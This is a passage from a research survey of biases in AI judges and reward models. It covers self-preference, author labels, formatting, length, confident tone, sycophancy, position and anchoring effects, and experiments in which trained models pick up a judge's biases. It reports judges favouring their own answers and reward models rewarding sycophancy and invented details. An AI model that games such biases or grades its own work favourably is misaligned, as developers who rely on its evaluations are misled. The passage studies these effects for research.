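*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used a different control and found that most of the bias remained. Twelve judges checked answers against individual criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text avoided commas or whether code passed a particular test. The team calculated how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

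On the instruction-following test, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1. On the programming test, eight were significantly above 1. Six of these were between about 1.2 and 2.2, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had a ratio of 6 and GPT-5 a ratio of 20. But a ratio of 20 can come from a small number of mistakes. GPT-5 got 97% of its programming verdicts right, so it must have passed other models' faulty code very rarely.

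GPT-5's mistakes might also be harder to spot, since a model that programs well fails mainly on hard problems. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, although it fell to zero in the easiest. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B dropped to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain more of its bias than of GPT-5's.

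The same judges graded medical conversations from HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective. After an adjustment for general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than a panel of five judges did, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points more. Two Llama 4 models were less likely to wrongly pass their own answers than other models' answers. In the instruction-following test, judges favoured their own output considerably more when they compared two answers directly, as they do for preference data, than when they checked criteria.

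### The effect of author labels

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models choose text instead of writing it, because written answers carry traces of their author's style. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 sets of 20 story elements picked from a fixed list of 200. Each model then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen them. The sets still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the source 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

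Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores, by up to 1.09 points, but other judges often scored the same sets highly too. The average advantage was 0.18 points after the team adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the leniency of each judge. It disappeared when they excluded two judges that gave nearly all sets similar scores. Individual judges still differed considerably, so some may have favoured their own sets while others marked theirs down.

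In a second experiment, the team told the judges that each set was either "your own selection" or from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Judges scored the same set 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own, whoever had really chosen it. All ten judges favoured the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of them gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's. In a repeat of the test with research proposals scored out of ten, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty and excitement by about 0.2 points but lowered those for feasibility by about 0.1.

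In the medical study, however, self-preference fell slightly, by about 0.09 positions, when Ansari and colleagues showed judges the real name of the model that had written each answer. A judge may not recognise a product name as its own, and names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier test in which the label "Claude" raised scores across three different judges. Developers can avoid both effects by hiding which model wrote each answer, but some methods reveal this by design. In self-refinement, for example, a model criticises and revises its own draft.

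### Competing explanations

Whether training can amplify self-preference depends on what causes the preference. If a judge adds a fixed bonus to any text it recognises as its own, the bonus cancels out when a model grades only its own answers. If the judge prefers text it finds predictable, it will favour the most typical of those answers, and each round of training could make the outputs more uniform. If the judge repeats mistakes it made when writing, training will reward those mistakes.

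The fine-tuning experiment is the most direct evidence for self-recognition. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was more closely related to a judge's ability to recognise its own output than to how predictable the text was to that judge. But the judges in the study by Awuni and colleagues favoured related models' answers without ever seeing their own, so self-recognition can't be the whole explanation. The label experiment shows that information about authorship can change a score, but not that judges identify the author without being told.

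Awuni and colleagues provide the best evidence for familiarity. They measured the probability each judge assigned to the opening of each answer, and text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable per token (a word or part of a word). Adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, because predictable text may also share other features with the judge's own writing, such as lists or hedging, that they didn't measure separately. The blind experiment with story elements counts somewhat against familiarity, because each judge's own choices should have been the most familiar to it, yet the judges didn't prefer them on average. However, the judges had only chosen those elements, not written them.

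A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggested shared errors as a simpler explanation. To grade an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question again and compare the results. Two runs of the same model are more likely to agree than runs of two different models, even when both runs are wrong. This could explain some of GPT-5's behaviour on the programming test, since a model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it the same way when checking the code.

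Roytburg and colleagues tested this indirectly by limiting their control to answers from other models that contained the same mistake as the judge's own. If shared errors were the main cause of the remaining self-preference, this should have removed most of it, but the results were similar to those of the main analysis, though less precise. Question difficulty explains far more of the raw figures in their study. On hard questions, judges were about as uncertain when assessing their own answers as when assessing another model's.

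### Whether stronger models are less biased

A more capable judge makes fewer mistakes overall, but its mistakes may favour its own answers more. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measured how often judges picked their own answer when it was objectively worse. In one set of results, the rate was 52% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 67% for one with 8 billion, and 78% and 82% for two models with 70 billion. In another set, the rates for the same four models were 44%, 65%, 68% and 44%, so the rate did not consistently rise with model size.

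Larger models fail fewer questions, and the ones they fail tend to be harder, which could produce such a rise without any favouritism. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, a clear trend remained among the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU.

| Parameters | How often the judge picks its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 54% | 3 points |
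| 7 billion | 53% | 10 points |
| 14 billion | 60% | 13 points |
| 32 billion | 68% | 17 points |
| 72 billion | 62% | 19 points |

The figures for the larger models are less certain, because the largest gave a wrong answer to only 50 of the questions.

This pattern does not hold across model families. Yang and colleagues found 13 judges that could reliably tell a clearly better answer from a worse one. Six favoured their own answers, four favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. One version of DeepSeek-V3 was close to neutral, but a later version, V3.2, had the second-strongest preference for its own answers of all 20 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself in the comparison with human ratings, whereas the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself in Yang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different methods, so the difference between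 the Claude results isn't clear evidence of a change between versions. Still, developers can't assume that a judge is neutral because it is capable or because an earlier version was neutral.

### Preference for AI-written text over human writing

All three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. But some of the human summaries were just lists of terse highlights from CNN, so a fair judge might well have preferred the model's version.

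In *AI-AI Bias*, models and human participants chose between items with human-written descriptions and items with descriptions written by a language model. The models picked the items with AI-written descriptions more often than the participants did.

Judges that favour their own output may be responding to its style without identifying the author. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which AI judges preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones. This preference seemed to depend more on the answers' length and language than on whether the judge could tell who had written them. In one experiment, long answers still scored highly when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. If style is the main cause, people could gain the same advantage by having a model rewrite their work, such as a job application that another model will screen.

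## Measurements of other biases in judges and reward models

If judges respond to the style of AI-written text rather than its author, researchers need to measure each element of that style separately. Long or well-formatted answers are often better answers too, so comparing winning and losing answers can't separate a judge's bias from a preference for quality. Most studies therefore use paired edits, which change one feature of an answer while keeping its content the same, and count how often the judge's verdict changes.

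### How paired edits work

Zhou and colleagues used this design for JudgeBiasBench, a test of 12 biases in 18 judges. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. To test for a bias towards confident tone, for example, they had a language model remove confident phrasing from the better answer and add it to the worse one. A second model then compared the edited answers, and the team discarded any pair where its choice no longer matched the human ranking. To test for position bias, they swapped the order of the answers instead of editing them. They tested each bias on between 291 and 500 pairs.

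The reversal rate is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. The table shows it for five prompted judges and two reward models. Reward models score one answer at a time, so the position test doesn't apply to them.

| Judge | Worse answer is longer | Has better formatting | Sounds more confident | Agrees with or flatters the user | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
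| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 22% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 18% | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 14% | 10% | 15% | 9% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 12% | 9% | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 22% | 18% | 27% | 46% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 8B) | 16% | 20% | 6% | 14% | – |
| AllenAI reward model (Llama 8B) | 38% | 35% | 21% | 20% | – |

Some of these reversals are noise, because any rewriting can change a close verdict. Across all the biases tested, the edits turned 288 of the Skywork model's correct verdicts into wrong ones and 243 wrong verdicts into correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. For the AllenAI model, the figures were 588 and 161, and accuracy fell by 14 points. The Skywork model's overall reversal rate was about half the AllenAI model's, but it lost about a tenth as much accuracy.

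JudgeBiasBench's design can also hide a bias. Its style tests put the tested feature in the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes long answers would look unbiased in the length test. The filtering step removes pairs that misled the second model, so the benchmark probably understates any bias that this model shares with the tested judges.

Reversal rates also depend on how close the answers are in quality. A reward gap of 0.2 can reverse the verdict on two answers that score 0.1 points apart, but not on two that score 1 point apart. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found stronger effects in a dataset where the answers were closer in quality. A 20% reversal rate in one study may therefore reflect a smaller bias than a 10% rate in another.

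For reward models, researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the change in score directly, but they still have to compare it with the usual spread of scores. In JudgeBiasBench, the edits reduced the better answer's average lead from 9.15 points to 8.54 for the Skywork model, and from 1.44 to 0.92 for the AllenAI model. The two drops are similar in points, but the Skywork model lost 7% of its lead and the AllenAI model 36%.

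### Formatting and length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs of answers with the same content, which a fair judge should call a tie. One set of pairs compared plain prose with markdown, the code chatbots use for bold text, headings and lists. Another compared an answer with a version almost three times as long that added no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature being tested minus the share for the other answer, so it runs from −1 to +1.

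| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. To check, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are very few, but their personal tastes probably don't explain such a wide gap.

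The judges didn't simply reward length. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers shorter answers is weak, because a score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means only six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one.

*Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, looked for features that explained why judges disagreed with people, rather than starting from a list of suspected biases. The team then edited answers on which judges and people had agreed. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the search drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, compared with 15.4% for a professional tone and 8.3%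 for technical jargon.

GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of the list tests and in 36.6% of separate tests that altered an answer's length, whereas in Soumik's results it was nearly neutral on both features. These findings may be compatible, because a judge can change many verdicts without consistently favoring either version. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list may also change what it seems to cover as well as how it looks.

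Reward models provide clearer evidence that length bias can favour either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on grade-school maths problems. Each reward model compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the same correct answer. A reward model without length bias would do equally well in both comparisons.

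The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, was no better than chance on the first comparison but usually picked the padded correct answer, apparently because it was longer. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, had the opposite problem and more often chose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Deducting points for length would therefore help the DeBERTa model but make the newer ones worse.

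The right correction for length may depend on the task, even for one reward model. The Skywork model was among those that penalised padding in maths, but on the more varied answers of RewardBench 2 its scores tended to rise with length (correlation 0.27). Longer answers may deserve some of that advantage.

### Confident tone and agreement with the user

All five reward models, by contrast, preferred confident answers. Fein and colleagues compared plainly stated answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the correct answer had this opening, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong and differed only in the hedge, all five models preferred the one without it, although that version is more likely to mislead a reader.

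The Skywork model reversed only 6% of its verdicts in JudgeBiasBench's test of confident tone. One likely reason is that the test mostly changed how emphatic an answer was, whereas the hedge is an explicit statement of doubt. Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically as a judge, reversed 68% in the same test.

To measure agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right without a hint, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but some of its apparent sycophancy is instability, because it chose the correct answer only 60% of the time even when the user suggested it. The AllenAI model is a clearer case of sycophancy, because it chose the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it but chose the user's wrong answer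 58% of the time.

### Position and earlier scores

Soumik found almost no position bias, with scores of 0.04 or less for all five judges. But the two answers in each pair were identical, so a judge could easily recognise a tie. JudgeBiasBench paired answers that differed, and putting the worse one first reversed between 8% and 53% of the prompted judges' correct verdicts. Fein and colleagues found that order affects reward models too, with results varying by 2% to 28% as they moved the correct option around in a list.

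A judge's verdict can also depend on scores from earlier rounds. In some systems, a model revises an answer until a judge accepts it, and the judge may see the previous score each time. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers picked at random from below the threshold.

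Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings when the prompt included a low earlier score. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Ratings of code reviews hardly changed. In a closer analysis of selected cases, the presence of a low earlier score mattered much more than its exact value. The prompt also gave the attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole effect. If a system shows judges earlier scores, one unlucky low score could make it harder for later versions to pass, even if they are much better.

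### Automated searches for unknown biases

A test with a fixed list of features can't find a bias that nobody suspected, so *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to search for biases in another. The searching model rewrites incorrect answers to include known biases, and the judge has to explain each mistake it then makes. The searching model uses these explanations to propose new biases, then tests them on questions with objectively correct answers. One bias it found was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information.

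The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open-weight judges. Adding one of these biases to the incorrect answers raised a judge's error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. Some of the biases may be due to chance, because the search kept any candidate that increased errors at all.

Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family had fewer biases, with 48 for the smallest and 19 for the largest. But the average bias added 10.1 percentage points to the largest model's error rate and only 4.5 to the smallest's. The smallest model was already wrong almost half the time, so its error rate had little room to rise.

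Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases in the same Skywork model that did well in JudgeBiasBench and topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. A language model proposed features that might raise the score, and other models edited answers to add or remove each one. The search kept features that the reward model favored and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored, then generated variations on them. Of 17 final candidates, 10 passed strict statistical tests on new prompts.

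The search found a preference for extra spaces between words. It began with a typing error in a sampled answer, and the first edits tested were spelling mistakes and repeated words, which both lowered the score. Adding extra spaces between words then raised the score by 0.91 points in that round. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41. The preference appeared for most kinds of conversational prompt, but not all.

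Wang and colleagues also found that, on questions about events that never happened, the Skywork model scored answers with made-up details 2.52 points higher than answers without them. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap gives the made-up answer a 93% chance of winning. Claude preferred the made-up answer only 16% of the time.

### Which biases matter for training

A bias is most dangerous in training when it favours the same feature across many prompts and the model can easily add that feature. A high reversal rate doesn't necessarily make a bias dangerous.

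Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 88% of equally good pairs, which is equivalent to adding 2 points to the first answer's reward. If the developer randomises the order, each answer gets this advantage half the time. An answer that is better by 1 point then wins 61% of its comparisons, instead of the 73% it would win without the bias. The developer needs about five times as many comparisons to be equally sure which answer is better, but the model can't learn to exploit the bias. The added noise also weakens other biases, so a 55–45 preference for formatting becomes roughly 52–48.

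Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown is just as strong. If its ties are split evenly, its score of +0.76 also means it picks the favoured answer 88% of the time. Unlike position, however, markdown is a feature the trained model can produce itself. In the idealised retraining loop, if K is large and quality is unrelated to formatting, such a judge would raise the share of answers with markdown from 10% to 45% in one round. GPT-4o's score of +0.10 is equivalent to a 55–45 preference, which the loop would also amplify, though more slowly. A small formatting bias can therefore do more harm than a large position bias, although only training experiments can show how closely real models match these calculations.

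Position bias is more serious when the order of the answers isn't random. For example, if the newest model's answer always comes first, a judge that favors the first answer will also favor the newest model.

Some formatting biases depend more on the type of prompt than others. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on a broad mix of prompts, and the Skywork reward model favoured only bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Training against this model could therefore spread bold text to all kinds of responses, but would probably spread lists only to instructions, where readers often want them.

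Selection acts only on differences between answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt, the absolute correlation between length and score averaged only 0.10 across the five reward models. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation across all of RewardBench 2 was 0.61. The two figures come from different prompts, but they suggest that a correlation across a whole dataset can greatly overstate the pressure on length during training.

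A model can add bold text, a confident opening or invented details to almost any answer without knowing more or reasoning better. Accurate details require the model to know them, but a judge that can't check details may reward invented ones equally.

Triple spaces are also easy to add, but language models seldom produce them, so the judge would rarely reward them. Models invent details much more often, and the reward gap for invented details was about six times as large. The preference for invented content is therefore the more dangerous of the two biases in training.

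### Limits of a single measurement

Most of these tests are too small to detect the slight biases that could grow over many rounds. With 50 pairs of equally good answers, a preference has to reach about 64–36 to differ from chance by two standard errors. With 500 pairs it has to reach about 54–46, and detecting a 52–48 preference takes around 2,500. A judge could therefore pass a test with a few hundred pairs and still have a 52–48 preference, which is enough to make a rare feature dominant in the idealised loop.

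Testing a judge alone doesn't show how much of its bias a model trained with it will pick up. Fein and colleagues didn't measure this, and they note that the base policy, the training algorithm and the sampling method may all affect it. The judges in most of these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

Training can also produce answers unlike any in the test. Paired edits usually change one feature moderately, whereas a model in training can change several features at once and push each to an extreme. A judge that slightly prefers an answer three times as long might reject one ten times as long, or might prefer it even more strongly.

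## Experiments that train a model against a biased judge

To measure how much of a judge's bias a model picks up, researchers have to train the model on the judge's verdicts, or at least use the judge to select among the model's answers, and count how often the feature the judge favors appears before and after. They also need a comparison run without the bias, because training changes a model's style for many other reasons.

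### A planted preference for bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) planted a formatting bias in reward models and traced its effect on the models trained against them. They removed samples with that formatting from a public dataset of comparisons. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting, and labelled the formatted answer as the winner. Each reward model, built on Llama 3 8B, scored 200 test pairs that also differed only in formatting.

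| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.7% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.4% | not reported | 79.5% |

The dataset held at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These few pairs probably had such a large effect because nothing else in the data contradicted them. The answers in each planted pair differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the label.

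These percentages measure how often the reward models favoured formatting, but not how strongly. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as a win just as a lead of 3 points does. The Bradley-Terry rule therefore can't convert the percentages into reward gaps.

The planted biases had a fairly modest effect under best-of-n selection. The team used a reward model with both biases to choose among answers from the chat version of Llama 3 8B. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold text went from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. In both cases the odds grew by a factor of only about 1.4, which is small for such strong selection. Other differences between the answers may have decided most of the choices. The model may also use bold text in nearly all its answers to some prompts and almost none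 to others, in which case the judge would rarely see answers to the same prompt that differ in their use of bold.

Training had a larger effect. The team started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to follow instructions but not on preferences, and used the same doubly biased reward model on 60,000 prompts. In one run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model wrote all its answers before training began. In another, it wrote them in three batches and was trained after each one. A third run used PPO, which scores new answers throughout training.

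| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27% |
| DPO, answers written once | 4% | 45% |
| DPO, answers written in three batches | 27% | 56% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% |
| Other developers' DPO in batches, ordinary reward model | 42% | 49% |
| Other developers' PPO, ordinary reward model | 8% | 57% |

After its first batch of 20,000 prompts, the batched DPO run was already about as biased as the run that used all 60,000 prompts at once. Based on the mathematics of selection, fresh answers probably matter because the reward model can reward bold text in very few pairs when only one answer in 250 has it. Once the first batch has made bold text more common, the next batch contains many more such pairs.

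The experiment's weakness is its lack of a control: Zhang and colleagues did not run batched DPO or PPO with a reward model free of planted pairs. The last two rows of the table show models that other developers trained from the same starting point, using reward models trained on more data and with no planted bias. One of those developers' models uses bold text more often than any model in the experiment. In a separate DPO test on the chat version of Llama 3, training with the reward model without planted pairs also increased both kinds of formatting. Because formatting can increase without planted pairs, the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase they caused.

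The team's survey of existing data is more informative about natural biases. In a collection of 700,000 ordinary comparisons, bold text appeared in 2.4% of the winning answers and 1.7% of the losing ones. A reward model trained on this collection scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs that differed only in bolding. The reward model's preference was almost uniform even though the difference in the data was less than one percentage point. The model it was built on may have contributed to this preference.

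The trained models also scored better on AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark that adjusts for length. The batched DPO model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 10% to 33%. However, the benchmark's judge is a version of GPT-4, and when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on their matched pairs, it preferred the bold version in 80% of them, preferred the plain version in 1%, and rated the rest as ties. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this judge having the same formatting bias.

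### A bias learned from correlation alone

The planted labels favoured formatting directly, but Hahm and colleagues show that a reward model can also acquire a bias that its labeller doesn't have. They studied the keyword "AI", starting with a version of Qwen2.5 7B whose answers were usually better when they contained it. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair for the reward model.

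When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time. But better answers tended to contain the keyword, so in 41% of the training pairs only the winner contained it, while in 0.1% only the loser did. Twenty human annotators, who together covered 1,000 prompts, produced a similar imbalance, 36% versus 1.3%.

A reward model trained on the pairs then scored the answer with the keyword higher in 77% of new pairs with similar content. The average gap over all pairs was 0.61 points in favor of the keyword. The training labels recorded only which answer had won, and the keyword predicted that well. A reward model based only on the keyword would have needed a gap of about 5.8 points to match the imbalance in the training pairs. The actual gap was about a tenth of this, so the reward model had apparently learned to predict the winners mostly from quality,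 though the keyword still raised its scores.

The team then varied how closely the keyword was linked to quality and measured how often it appeared in answers to 500 prompts.

| Starting model | Link between keyword and quality | Method | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Strong | PPO or DPO | 19% | Nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Strong | Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Weak | Best-of-16 | 11% | 33% |
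| Qwen2.5 7B | Negligible | Best-of-16 | Not stated | No increase |
| Qwen3 4B | None found | PPO | 10% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None found | PPO | 11% | 15% |

In the key control, the "negligible" row, answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, and the keyword did not spread. A weak link tripled the keyword's rate, even though answers containing it were only slightly better. A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so a small but reliable advantage can decide a large share of the pairs. Using only the best and worst of four answers probably increased the imbalance further.

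In the first three rows, the keyword could have spread even with an unbiased judge, because selecting better answers also selects for the keyword. Hahm and colleagues confirmed this with four independent reward models. All four preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar, yet best-of-n with these models still made the keyword more common. The covariance theorem covers this case, where the feature and quality are related in the base policy.

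The last two rows come closer to isolating the reward model's learned bias. These starting models had no such link, and when the team selected among their answers with an independent reward model, the keyword became slightly rarer. The team then trained them with reward models fitted to the biased pairs, and the keyword became more common. But the increases were much smaller than in the main experiment, and with 500 test prompts, a rise from 11% to 15% is close to what chance could produce. The figures also come from the point in training with the highest win rate, so the keyword may have been more common at other points.

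These increases are also far below what the idealised formula predicts. The PPO runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which corresponds to an optimisation strength of 1,000. At that strength, a reward gap of 0.01 would raise a feature from 10% of answers to more than 99.9%. An ordinary run can stop far short of the optimum the formula describes, so estimates of how far a slight bias will spread depend on the length of training as well as the penalty.

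Hahm and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They mixed pairs in which only the winner had the keyword into an ordinary set of human comparisons, at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. Keyword growth under best-of-n first appeared at 5%, where it was about as large as with the original data. In the formatting experiment, less than 1% was enough to bias a reward model, perhaps because the planted pairs differed only in formatting. The keyword pairs also differed in quality, so the reward model could fit their labels by learning quality instead of the keyword.

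Nine other features, including brand promotion and political messages, also spread under best-of-n when the team linked them to quality. The team acknowledges that it is not known whether ordinary training produces such links. Weaker links are plausible. For example, if a base model uses headings mainly on subjects it knows well, a fair labeller would prefer many of the answers with headings, and a reward model could learn to reward the headings themselves.

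### From labellers' preferences to reward gaps

Shapira and colleagues look at the more familiar case, in which the labellers themselves have a slight preference. They work out when it becomes a reward gap. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and pair each answer that agrees with each answer that corrects the user. If P is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair, the bias in the labels is

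B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs

If labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry rule and the reward model fits their choices perfectly, the average reward gap equals B. A 55 to 45 preference in every pair gives a gap of 0.2, as in the earlier bullet-point example.

Real reward models fit the labels imperfectly. If ε is the average error in the probabilities that the reward model predicts for these pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, Shapira and colleagues prove that

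reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1, an average error of one percentage point lowers the guaranteed gap by 0.11. A 55–45 preference still guarantees a gap of at least 0.09, but a 52–48 preference, for which B is 0.08, doesn't guarantee a positive gap. A slight bias in the labels may well survive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bias can even reverse. In one constructed example with four possible answers, the labels favour agreement (B = 0.32), but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07 because the preferences contradict one another and no set of scores can reproduce them.

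The theory applies to any labeller, human or AI. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some of the bias in human labels comes from labellers who share the user's misconception and prefer the answer that confirms it. They conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses between the answers.

Their experiments used three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and planted no bias in them. The prompts were questions with known answers in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, and each reward model scored all 128. The answers written to agree scored higher on the 30 to 40% of prompts mentioned earlier, a share that was similar for all three reward models. The instructions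 probably also affected the tone of the answers, and the team did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the difference in scores may come from the reward models favouring encouraging language.

To test whether the gaps predicted drift, the team divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n on a version of Llama 3 8B that had not written the answers used to measure the gaps. As n increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, with the same model and selection method throughout. Part of this result follows from the design, because the team used the same reward model to measure the gaps and choose the answers. Still, gaps measured on one model's instructed answers predicted the drift in another model's ordinary answers.

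A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the starting model, but this comparison is harder to interpret. The measured gaps favoured correction on most prompts, so their signs alone would not have predicted an overall increase in sycophancy. The PPO version was also an existing public model, and the reward model used to train it may have had different gaps.

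### Judges that favour models trained on their output

Training can also produce a model that a particular judge favors without using that judge's verdicts. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate each set of answers. These "student" models competed in pairs, judged by the two models that had taught them.

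For each student, the team calculated the percentage by which the win rate from its own teacher exceeded the average of its win rates from both judges. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' percentages. If the students are equally good and each teacher awards its own student 60% of the wins, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. Because both judges see the same answers, the score doesn't depend on one student being better than the other.

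| Teachers and judges | Score with Mistral 7B students | Score with Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins. The measure detects only differences between judges, so two judges that favor the same irrelevant features would score zero. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 therefore don't show that these judges are fair.

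The effect was smaller when the judge and the teacher were less closely related. For Mistral students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they came from older series by the same developers. The effect also shrank as the team replaced more of the teacher's answers with human writing or other models' answers, but there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

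The comparison of training methods is the result most relevant to AI judges. The score was 23.6% when students imitated the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% when the teacher chose between existing answers and the student learned from those choices through DPO. When the student was not trained and only saw examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt, the score was −2.7%, which gives a rough idea of how far it can stray from zero by chance. Each verdict gives the student only a single choice, without the wording, layout and tone contained in the teacher's full answers. The large scores in this study therefore mostly concern copying a judge's writing, and the evidence for transfer through its verdicts is much weaker.

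The judges could barely tell which answers came from their own students. GPT-4o was right in 52% of paired tests, where guessing would give about 50%. A small trained classifier could tell three students apart with 82% accuracy, so the answers contained recognisable traces of the teacher. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

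### Very weak preferences

Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing a slight bias by giving the judge a preference unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen models (1 and 1.7 billion parameters) write lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the same model, prompted or fine-tuned to favor a particular animal, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The models that wrote the lists were trained on these scores for 80 steps of GRPO.

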